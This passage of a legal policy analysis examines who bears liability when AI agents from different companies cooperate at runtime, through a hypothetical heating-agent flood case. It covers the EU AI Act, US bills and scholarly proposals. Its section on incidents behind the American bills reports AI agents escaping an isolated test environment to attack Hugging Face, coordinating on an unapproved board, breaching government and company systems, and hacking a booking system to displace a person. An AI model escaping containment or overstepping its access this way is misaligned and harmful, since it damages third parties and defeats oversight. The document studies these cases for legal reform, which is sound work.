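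So A can't defend itself by arguing that its agent dropped the frost limit on its own initiative, and C can't argue that its agent, rather than C, decided to turn off the heating. A can still blame company C, though in effect not C's software, by arguing that C should have built in a temperature check. C can still argue that A should have passed on the limit.

This does not help Ben much, because the companies' best arguments were about each other. He still has to prove negligence or a defect, since the statute creates no new liability. The statute could apply to users as well as companies, according to the National Law Review's *New California AI Laws Taking Effect in 2026* (2025). That does not weaken Ana's position, because her defence is that she set a frost limit.

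The foreseeability defence could partly revive the old excuse that the software did it alone. A might argue that nobody could have predicted how its agent and C's would behave together, which is close to that excuse, and courts will have to separate the two. A's argument is weak in Ana's case, because anyone who tests a coordinating agent would think of checking whether it passes on limits.

### The EU's AI Act does not compensate victims

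Under the AI Act, a company's duties depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A, B and C are each the provider of their own agent. Ana is not a deployer, because heating her flat is a personal purpose.

A might also be a deployer of C's agent, depending on whether A used the agent under its own authority. That is as uncertain here as it is in agency law.

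Article 25 deals with the value chain, meaning the companies that contribute to one AI system, but its main rules concern high-risk systems. A company can become the provider of a high-risk system that another company built if it

- puts its own name on the system;
- substantially modifies it; or
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

If A's agent put C's household heating agent in charge of keeping pressure safe in a town's heating network, A could become the provider of a high-risk system. C would normally have to cooperate by supplying information, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses beforehand.

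The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, tool or service used in it. The agreement has to cover the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its own duties. Most free and open-source suppliers are exempt. A company can hardly negotiate such an agreement with a supplier its software has only just found, so the rule may discourage open search for high-risk work. But if C's standard terms counted as a written agreement, an agent could accept them without anyone reading them.

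An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules. Even then, the duties would probably not cover Ana's thermostat.

Regulators can already fine companies under other parts of the Act, such as for failing to disclose certain interactions with AI, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Ben would receive none of that money, and the Act gives him no right to damages. However, a breach of one of the Act's safety rules could help him prove a defect under the EU's product liability directive.

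The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, was meant to help people in Ben's position more directly. When a victim sued for fault under national law, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The directive might have helped Ana too, because unlike the product liability directive, it did not exclude purely financial loss where national law allowed such a claim. But it would not have determined which of several companies was at fault.

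### Singapore offers guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations that deploy agents to limit what an agent can access, keep people meaningfully accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do.

The framework covers systems with several agents and notes that their interactions can produce unexpected results. It relies largely on organisations to settle responsibilities with outside suppliers by contract. That is sensible for a fixed team or an approved list, but in an open search the companies have no chance to negotiate.

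The framework is voluntary, and ignoring it does not make a company liable. But a claimant in a negligence case could cite it as evidence of what a careful company does. A gave an unknown agent control of a thermostat without testing the agent, which would be hard to reconcile with the framework's advice on limiting access.

### The incidents behind the American bills

Several of the American bills respond to AI agents that broke into computer systems. In the largest case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the research organisation METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

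No human assembled that team either, but OpenAI had built and was running every agent in it, so no one disputed which company's agents were responsible.

OpenAI has also admitted that its agents broke into a non-public Medicare portal belonging to the Australian government, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Information Age attributes that breach to a single agent. LawAI also lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into outside systems during testing, and cites Google's disclosure that Gemini hacked three companies in May.

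The Australian gym-booking case is the closest to Ben's. A man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. Axios reports that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Like Ben, that person lost out because of a stranger's request to an AI agent. But only one agent was involved, so there was no handoff to argue about.

None of these accounts involves agents from different companies finding each other during a task. That may explain why the bills are mostly written for cases with one developer and one user.

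### The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules

The Trump administration wants the threat of lawsuits to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. On October 9 the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

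Existing law may not do what Bessent wants. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful their developers must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Stanciuc also reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

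These doubts are strongest for hacking. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, and a company whose agent breaks into a system unprompted may not have intended anything. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also finds no clear answer in existing law. Ben is better off here because negligence does not require intent.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that the maker was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms for all four are still forming.

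Anat Lior of Drexel University is more optimistic about proving fault. Lior argues that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. A court might do the same if a heating agent turns off the heating in January. But a car is one machine, usually with one manufacturer to blame, while the court in Ben's case would have to infer which of three agents was at fault.

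Hacking law could apply to Ana's case even though nobody broke into anything. Baker McKenzie describes a suit by an online marketplace against the developer of an AI agent that shopped through customers' accounts. A federal judge found that the agent had probably broken the hacking law, and that a customer's permission was not necessarily enough. The order against the agent is on hold during an appeal. If the maker of Ana's thermostat had banned outside agents, it might argue that C had no right to use the device even with Ana's consent.

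### A bill about hacking

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, called AI agents a product and argued that "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). This put him at odds with the White House. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments there, which Trump called "morally binding".

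Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law is flexible enough to apply to AI, but he also wanted new rules. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that these included a right for consumers to sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack, and strict liability for serious injuries or deaths linked to an AI-related cyber incident. Neither would help Ben, whose loss involved no cyberattack or injury.

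Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act the next day, in a press release that Targeted News Service carries. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as already introduced. It would amend the federal hacking law, with different tests for operators and developers. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the main terms:

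- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could take both to court.

Both kinds of liability would be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy has raised the possibility of prison for executives.

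The different tests would matter for a team that formed at runtime. Suppose Ana's thermostat had been locked and C's agent had broken into it. C could be liable as the developer because it should have known what its agent could do. A might count as an operator of C's agent because A's software put it to work, but A had never heard of C and could not have known that C's agent would hack anything. A test based on knowledge protects a company that lets software choose its partners, especially if nobody at the company reviews the choice.

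### A draft that drops the question of care

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. The draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

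Ben is such a third party. If the draft covers his kind of loss, he would no longer have to argue about how much testing a careful developer does, but he would still have to prove which agents caused the flood.

The title of Trahan's press release, which Targeted News Service reproduces, refers to harms that developers' own agents cause. On that reading, A would answer for A's agent and C for C's. The title does not settle whether C's agent counts as one of A's once A's software recruits it. If it does not, and C has no money, Ben would recover little from C even under strict liability.

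### The AI LEAD Act might make A pay for C

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, S. 2937, on September 29, 2025. The bill would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems and settle several points that are uncertain or unfavourable for Ben and Ana today.

All AI systems would be products, so C could not argue that it provides a service. The definition includes software that makes predictions, which gives Ben a better claim against B over the forecast. "Harm" includes financial injury, so Ana could claim for her missing 100,000. A developer would be strictly liable for a defective product, even to someone it never dealt with. For a defective design, the claimant would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, but a frost check is an easy alternative to describe.

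The bill also covers deployers, meaning anyone who "uses or operates" an AI system for personal or commercial use, or for use by a third party. A deployer would normally be liable only if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A gave C's agent an incomplete instruction for a task of the kind C had invited, so it did neither.

But under section 302, a deployer can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. If using C's agent on Ana's behalf makes A a deployer of that agent, section 302 could make A pay for the harm caused by C's missing frost check.

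Suppose again that A has 20% of the fault, B 30% and C 50%, that C is insolvent with only 10,000, and that each company otherwise owes only its own share. A would owe Ben 20,000 for its own agent and 50,000 in C's place, and B would owe 30,000, so Ben would be paid in full. A could then claim C's 10,000 and would bear the remaining 60,000. Unlike the ordinary rules on contribution, this puts the whole shortfall on A, the company whose software chose C.

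A would argue that C operated the agent and A was only a customer. That argument does not settle the matter, because the definition includes those who use a system. But the drafters were probably thinking of a business that licenses AI software, not an agent that hires another for a few minutes.

The definition of "deployer" may also be too broad. It includes people who use AI for personal purposes, as Ana does. If A went bankrupt, Ben could try to make Ana pay for A's defective agent. Congress could avoid this by excluding consumers from section 302.

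The bill's rule on shared fault is confusing. If a developer and a deployer both contributed, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by" its own conduct. Joint and several liability makes each party liable for the whole loss, but "portion" suggests a share. Ben would argue that A's portion is 100,000 because A's dropped limit was a cause of the entire flood, while A would argue that it is 20,000.

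That rule also does not cover several developers, such as A, B and C. State law on joint liability would presumably apply, so Ben's result would still depend on whether he lived in California or Florida.

Two other parts of the bill would help in an open search. One would bar developers and deployers from using terms and conditions to waive a victim's rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. The other would require a foreign developer, before offering its AI in the country, to name a permanent US resident to accept court papers and to give the attorney general its full legal name and address. If C complied, Ben would at least know whom to sue.

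Another House bill deals more directly with identifying agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want NIST to write standards for identifying AI agents on a network and whoever is behind them. NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations. A small company like C could therefore ignore them, although A could refuse to hire agents that did not comply.

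### Would a federal law override the states?

Ben currently depends almost entirely on state law, including AB 316 and the rules on joint liability. A federal law could improve his position or take away some of those rules.

The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. So a California court could probably still require C to justify its design, rather than require Ben to prove there was a better one.

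The draft Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, would go further by overriding state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), but none of those duties would provide compensation for Ben.

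AB 316 might survive such a law because it governs what defendants can argue in court rather than how they develop AI, though a developer would have good reason to argue otherwise. The draft may never become law, since many observers doubted that it would pass, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

A separate Senate draft from Republican Marsha Blackburn would expose developers to claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. It would also override some state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

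None of these federal proposals has become law, and any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new AI bills for January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bills are expected to require independent testing and may clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, but it identifies no specific bill. Any bill Democrats pass will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.

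## What new rules have been proposed?

Scholars and expert groups have considered teams like Ana's more directly than lawmakers have, and their proposals range from leaving tort law almost unchanged to paying victims from an industry fund. Any amounts below again assume that A has 20% of the fault for the flood, B 30% and C 50%, and that C can pay only 10,000 of Ben's 100,000 loss.

### Leave the law mostly as it is

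Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that tort law needs a few adjustments, not an overhaul. On this view, AI agents are mostly like other products, and where they are unusually complex or opaque, courts have faced similar problems before.

One of Herbosch's examples is medical negligence. When a doctor fails to treat an illness, nobody may know whether the treatment would have worked. Many American states let the patient claim for the lost chance of recovery. If relaying Ana's frost limit would have prevented the flood in only 400 of 1,000 test runs, a court that borrowed this rule could order A to pay Ben 40,000 instead of nothing.

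Herbosch would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. If A's agent dropped limits because A had trained it on too few tasks with limits, Ben would not have to describe a safer design. Many states require that description when the claim is for a design defect.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main rule for general-purpose AI models, partly because it can take account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. But courts would have to develop the rule so that a victim could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, or did something much like a crime or an intentional wrong. Turning off the heating in an empty flat in January arguably meets the first test. Ben could use the rule against C if courts applied it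 to companies that build agents as well as to those that train models.

Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some financial losses, where a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. That would help Ana if an agent stole her 100,000, but probably not if it sent the money to the wrong supplier by mistake.

Neither set of changes alters how several companies share a loss. A and C, and perhaps B, would pay Ben, but in Florida he would still receive only 60,000. A defender of existing law could answer that defendants without money are an old problem, and that lawmakers can require insurance, as they do for trucking companies. That answer is reasonable for the flood, because A and C each made a mistake that Ben can identify, but it is weak when every agent worked properly by itself, since Ben would then have no careless company to sue.

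California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The case may show how much care courts expect, but it concerns one company's agents, so it is unlikely to settle how strangers share liability when their agents work together.

### Presume that the coordinating agent's developer is responsible

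Srinivasan wants legislators to say who is liable when agents from several companies combine without direct human authorisation. She lists three options without choosing one. Two, joint and several liability and liability in proportion to fault, already exist in some states. The third is a rebuttable presumption that the coordinating agent's developer "bears primary responsibility", which holds unless the defendant disproves it.

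There is a good case for this, because A chose the other agents, wrote their instructions and was the only company to exchange messages with both. *Delegation Rights* suggests that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. That is often the company in A's position, although C was better placed to build a frost check. Ben would collect 100,000 from A without working out which agent did what. If A then recovered 30,000 from B and 10,000 from C, it would be left paying 60,000.

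How much the presumption would help Ben depends on what A would have to prove to escape liability. If A only had to prove reasonable care, the presumption would just shift the burden of proof, and A would still lose because its agent dropped the frost limit. If A could escape by showing that another agent was also at fault, it would point to C's missing check, and Ben would gain little. Ben would benefit most from a version that let A escape only by proving that something outside the team, such as a power cut, caused the harm.

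Applying the presumption to the developer is also questionable. Suppose a company downloads a free coordinating agent, runs it for customers and switches on open search. That company decides whether unknown agents may join the team, so the presumption would fit the operator better. In Ana's case, A is both the developer and the operator.

A would object to paying for faults in software it cannot inspect. Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for the company behind a coordinating agent an open legal question, and warn that it could deter people from using agents if companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. But freight carriers are already liable for later carriers' mistakes, and A, unlike Ben, can reduce its exposure by switching off open search or hiring only insured agents.

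### Hold a "commercial and technological unit" jointly liable

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), written by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies for the European Commission, proposes a rule for companies that cooperate "on a contractual or similar basis" to provide parts of one unit. If the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that makes someone liable, but not which part, all the companies that might be responsible would be jointly and severally liable.

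The Expert Group gives the example of a smart burglar alarm. One company makes the alarm, another makes the smart-home system it connects to, and a third runs the underlying platform. A burglar breaks in and the alarm does not alert the police. The owner can rule out the installer but cannot tell which of the three companies failed. Because contracts link the companies' technology and marketing, the owner can claim the whole loss from any of them.

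A single manufacturer would once have made the whole alarm, and the Expert Group sees no reason why the owner should be worse off now that several companies make it. The group also worries that companies might split up their products to hide who is responsible. The companies are also better placed than the owner to control how the parts interact, and they can agree in advance who will pay for accidents.

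The Expert Group would look at three things to decide whether companies form a unit.

| Factor | A team that A and C built together | Ana's team |
|---|---|---|
| Joint or coordinated marketing | Likely | None |
| Technical interdependence | High | High during the task, but through a protocol open to anyone |
| A specific or exclusive combination | Yes | No, since another heating agent could have done the job |

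Ana's team probably fails the test. It resembles another of the Expert Group's examples, in which the alarm may not have worked because the internet connection dropped. The internet provider is normally outside the unit, because the alarm could use another provider's connection. The provider might be inside the unit if it had marketed its service as part of the package.

So the proposal would help victims of fixed teams most and leave out many victims of open search. Legislators could widen it to cover all companies whose agents worked on the same task. Ben would not need the wider rule for the flood as it happened, because he can identify A's and C's mistakes. In the earlier variant, either C's agent or a fourth company D's turned off the heating, and nobody can tell which. If D was not careless, the rule for two careless shooters does not apply, so Ben would need the wider rule. It would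 let him claim from either company if he showed that each would be liable if its own agent's command was the one that got through. If D would not be liable even then, the wider rule would not help him.

Widening the rule would weaken one of its justifications, because C and D had never heard of each other and could not have agreed how to share the cost. A registry could solve this by requiring every company that lists an agent to accept a standard agreement on sharing losses. The companies would then also be cooperating under a contract, which would bring them closer to the original proposal.

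### Treat the team as a firm, or set up a fund

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that company law could be a model for groups of AI agents. A group may do something that no single agent is fully responsible for. The law already treats a company as one legal entity, so someone hurt by its product can sue the company without finding out which employee made the mistake.

But a firm has a name, an address and usually some money, and it outlasts a single task, whereas Ana's team owned nothing and broke up when its task ended. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that groups of agents would need new technical and legal structures, including a reliable way to identify the agents responsible. Legislators could require each team to have insurance before it starts work. Without insurance, Ben could collect on a judgment against the team only if the companies behind it had to pay.

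In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) propose a more detailed scheme, with different rules for different relationships between people and software. The scheme is based on their 2021 book *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence*.

Under one proposed rule, a person or organisation that delegates a task to a program that makes its own decisions would answer for the program's wrongs. The proposal's examples include a Hong Kong investor who sued a broker for $23 million over losses from a trading computer. The broker would be liable if the computer breached the broker's duties to the investor. Such liability could cover financial loss, so it might also help Ana recover her missing 100,000.

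The rule makes the "user/operator" liable, so it needs careful wording to define that term. If it meant Ana, she would have to pay Ben. The broker example suggests that it means A instead, since A used software to do what it had promised a customer. Whether A also used C's agent in this sense is the same dispute as in agency law.

Beckers and Teubner would give a program limited legal personhood, so that the program could commit a wrong for which its principal answers. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would reach a similar result without personhood, by making operators answer for autonomous software as they would for a human helper doing the same job.

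When people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their decisions, Beckers and Teubner would hold the whole network liable. In their example, journalists use algorithms to sort leaked documents and wrongly accuse someone. The victim would sue mainly the company at the centre, usually the producer, which could then recover from the others according to how much each benefited and how much control it had. A looks like the centre of Ana's team, but the proposal fits her case poorly because no person worked closely with the agents after she made her request.

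Finally, Beckers and Teubner propose a fund for harm from programs that interact without human involvement, as in the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs reinforced each other's actions and share prices plunged. Prosecutors blamed one trader's false orders, but Beckers and Teubner attribute most of the damage to the programs' reactions. Companies in the industry would pay into the fund according to market share, and a public agency would run it.

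The fund is a last resort, so it probably would not pay for Ben's flood, in which A and C made identifiable mistakes. It would be more useful if each agent had worked properly and only their interaction froze the pipes. Even then, the agents' combined decisions would have to breach a legal duty. Heating agents have no detailed rules to breach, as programs in financial markets do, so the agency might have to ask whether one competent heating engineer, knowing everything the three agents knew between them, would have left the flat unheated.

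Careful companies would object to paying for careless ones, since contributions based on market share do not fall when a company tests its agents. Beckers and Teubner partly address this objection by letting the agency order companies to prevent further harm, for instance by slowing down interactions, making actions reversible or shutting down a dangerous system. An agency for AI agents might require agents to pass on the user's limits with every task they hand off.

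The Expert Group would instead use a fund to pay victims who have a valid claim but cannot collect. In Florida, A, B and C would pay Ben 60,000 between them, and such a fund could pay the 40,000 that C still owed. This fund would be simpler to run because a court would already have decided who was liable and for how much.

### Attach responsibility to each delegation

Tomašev and colleagues propose building responsibility into each handoff of work between agents. An agent would divide a task into parts whose results it could check, and agree with the recipient on how to check each part before handing it over. The result of the check would help determine payment, reputation and liability. The agent could also pass on only the permissions needed for that part.

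In a longer chain, each agent would monitor the next and send a signed report back up. If C's agent had hired a fourth company's agent, A's agent would rely on C's report about that agent instead of monitoring it directly. An independent body could certify that C's monitoring was sound.

In Ana's case, such a check could easily miss the problem. A's agent asked for the biggest possible saving, and C's agent delivered it. Judged against that instruction, C's work would pass, and A would be blamed for giving an incomplete instruction. A might then have to pay Ben everything, even though a frost check by C would have prevented the flood. Ben is also not a party to any of these agreements, so he would still need tort law or a new statute to enforce them.

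Tomašev and colleagues would reduce this problem by having agents question ambiguous requests and bring in a human where necessary. They also call for stricter "liability firebreaks" for actions that nobody can undo. Under one version of this rule, A would have had to accept liability for the rest of the chain before its agent handed over the thermostat, or else stop and ask Ana. Ben could then have claimed from A, or Ana might have noticed that her frost limit was missing.

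*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) doubts that following the links will usually lead to a single culprit. It describes agents as making promises to each other, and expects courts will more often have to compromise between several contributors. But it argues that investigators can still locate a failure if they have a fixed, detailed record of what each agent promised. C's agent card might include a promise to control the heating but not one to check for frost, so responsibility could still be disputed even with such a record.

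*Delegation Rights* instead assigns responsibility by role. An agent's provider answers for actions outside the agent's authority, the platform the agent uses answers for careless security, and the account holder answers for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a required warning. Ana did neither, so she would not be responsible. But the scheme has no rule for dividing a loss among several providers.

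Blycha and colleagues want every agent to be linked to an identifiable person or company. They point out that protocols such as A2A can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an independent registry would tie each agent to one or more legal persons. The agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and the system would check its actions against those terms and the relevant law as it worked. AULA also includes a way to revoke an agent's authority.

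The system could have blocked the command to turn off Ana's heating if the terms attached to her thermostat had included the frost limit. But someone would have had to write that limit into the terms correctly, and Blycha and colleagues list drafting among the limitations of their design, along with participants who stay outside the system. A could avoid much of the second problem by refusing to hire unregistered agents.

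AULA would leave ordinary tort liability in place. Under the proposal, Ben would learn that A and C were the companies behind the agents that failed, but a court would still have to decide how much each owed him.

### Can any rule share out responsibility fairly?

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) divide responsibility for an outcome into shares among the people and AI agents involved. They argue that beyond a certain level of autonomy, no such division can meet four conditions at once.

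1. **Attributability.** Only someone whose actions affected the chance of the outcome can have a share.
2. **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given what they did and knew.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one share must be above a set minimum, so that responsibility is not spread too thinly to mean anything.
4. **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

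The theorem applies when people and AI agents react to one another in a loop, as traders and trading programs do. An agent's autonomy score is the product of two fractions: how much of its action its human supervisor would not approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent with fractions of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.72.

Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest loop that contains both people and AI agents, and let *a* be the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in such loops. The proof then has four steps:

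- No member can predict certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − *a*, because part of what the agents do is hidden from the others.
- By the foreseeability condition, no member's share can be above 1 − *a* either.
- Only members of the loop affected those outcomes, so only they can have shares, which add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*).
- Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

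For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each member can have a share of at most 0.3. The shares then add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the formula on 3,000 invented systems. This confirmed that their model was consistent, but not that real systems behave the same way.

The theorem does not cover Ana's team, because she took no further part after making her request and no loop included a person. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that one-way chains cause no difficulty at any level of autonomy. They also assume a fixed network, whereas open search can add members during a task. If A's agent had kept asking Ana for decisions and adapting to her answers, the two would have formed a loop with a threshold of only 0.5. Consulting her could make the theorem apply, but it would probably also lower the agent's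 autonomy score.

The proof's first step is doubtful. It assumes that uncertainty about an agent's decisions limits how well anyone can predict the outcome, but some outcomes are likely regardless of how the agent decides. People can foresee that pipes may burst in an unheated flat in January without knowing how C's agent makes decisions.

The foreseeability condition is also much stricter than the law. Suppose a driver speeds through a village, knowing there is a 5% chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone. Under this condition, the driver can bear at most 5% of the responsibility, and the other 95% may belong to nobody, even though no AI was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their threshold only by assuming that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1. Under negligence law, a driver who should have foreseen that general kind of harm can be liable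 for all of it.

The theorem does not apply to a no-fault rule, because such a rule drops the foreseeability condition. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that a legal system can keep highly autonomous agents if it drops some of its conditions. Their example is a human overseer who takes responsibility despite having no effect on the outcome, which also violates the attributability condition. Making A pay without proof of fault is easier to defend, because A's agent did affect the outcome.

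Other proposals give up different conditions:

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for A | The limit based on foreseeability |
| Joint and several liability | The need for the amounts companies owe Ben to add up to exactly one loss, since each owes all of it |
| Treating the team as a firm | The need to show that each member affected the outcome |
| An industry fund | The need for those who pay to have foreseen or affected the outcome |

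Joint liability only postpones the problem, because the company that pays Ben will want the others to contribute, and the companies' shares must add up to the whole loss. A court could divide the loss by fault, by benefit or equally. None of these methods requires a company's share to match the probability it could have assigned to the flood.

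## What does each rule lead developers to do?

The rule for dividing a loss also affects what companies do before anything goes wrong. C will add a frost check if it expects the check to save more in damages than it costs, and the saving depends on how much of the loss C would have to pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the general point that when several parties can each reduce a risk, a party that would lose nothing will tend to do too little to reduce it.

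### The same flood under different rules

Suppose a year of jobs like Ana's carries a 20% chance of one flood that costs a neighbour 100,000. The expected loss is 20% of 100,000, or 20,000. Each company can take one precaution. A can make its agent pass along every limit, B can make its agent state its assumptions, and C can add a frost check. Each precaution costs 2,000 a year and lowers the chance of a flood by five percentage points, which cuts the expected loss by 5,000, so all three are worth taking. Together they lower the chance to 5% and cut the total expected cost, including the precautions, from 20,000 to 11,000.

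A company that considers only its own finances counts only the damages it would pay. Under strict liability, cutting the chance of a flood by five percentage points is worth more than 2,000 to a company only if it would have to pay more than 40,000 after a flood. The table applies this test, with 20% of the fault again assigned to A, 30% to B and 50% to C.

| Strict liability rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Who takes care | Chance of a flood |
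|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several, and everyone can pay | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | C | 15% |
| Several, and C has only 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | Nobody | 20% |
| Joint and several, A and B cover C's shortfall by fault | 36,000 | 54,000 | 10,000 | B | 15% |
| Joint and several, A covers the shortfall | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | A | 15% |
| Joint and several, A and B pay equal amounts | 45,000 | 45,000 | 10,000 | A and B | 10% |

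In the first row, C's precaution saves it 2,500, so C takes it. A would save only 1,000 and B only 1,500, so neither takes its precaution.

When C has only 10,000 to lose, its saving falls to 500 and it stops taking care too. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why. A company with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it loses everything either way.

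Joint and several liability moves C's unpaid share to A and B, which gives them more reason to take care. If they split the shortfall by fault, A's precaution saves it 1,800 and B's saves it 2,700, so only B takes care, although B has the weakest connection to the flood. If A and B pay equal amounts, both take care. Equal shares do better only because of the numbers in this example. If each precaution cost 2,300, B would still take care under the split by fault, but nobody would under equal shares.

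### Why no division works for all three

Three companies cannot each pay more than 40,000 of a 100,000 loss. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies a general version of this problem, in which people produce something together and nobody can see how hard each of them worked.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes, works through the proof. The team earns *x*, which depends on everyone's effort. Member *i* receives a payment *sᵢ*(*x*) that depends only on *x*, and the payments add up to *x*.

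- The team does best if each member keeps adding effort until the last bit adds only as much to *x* as it costs that member.
- Member *i* receives only a fraction *sᵢ*′ of whatever it adds to *x*, so it stops too early unless that fraction is 1.
- The fractions must add up to 1, so they cannot all be 1 if the team has two or more members.

Border calls this short version a "fake proof" because it does not cover payments that jump at some value of *x*, and then gives a longer proof that does.

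Applied to damages, the theorem would require each company to lose a full euro for every euro of expected damage it failed to prevent. Three companies would then together pay three euros for each euro Ben lost.

The theorem assumes that effort can vary smoothly. When precautions are all-or-nothing, dividing the loss sometimes works. If each precaution cost 1,500, a company would take it when it had more than 30,000 to lose, so an equal split of about 33,333 each would be enough to motivate all three, provided C could pay. Dividing the loss therefore does less harm when precautions are cheap, as a frost check probably is.

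One solution is to collect more than the victim lost. A court could charge each company a little over 40,000, give Ben 100,000 and pay the rest to the state. American courts do something similar when they award punitive damages, but they normally reserve those for conduct much worse than carelessness. The higher charge also would not work on C, which has only 10,000.

Joint liability can also make matters worse. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, modelled two companies that dump waste at the same site, and found what they call a "domino" effect. Suppose A and C have no money and B has 60,000. B could install a leak alarm that would cut flood damage from 100,000 to 80,000. Under joint liability B loses its whole 60,000 either way, so the alarm saves it nothing. Under several liability B pays only its own share, so the alarm would cut its bill from 30,000 to 24,000. Kornhauser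 and Revesz conclude that the better rule depends on how much money each company has.

### What changes under negligence

Holmstrom's problem arises because nobody knows who made too little effort. In a negligence case, the court tries to find out, and a company that took proper care owes nothing.

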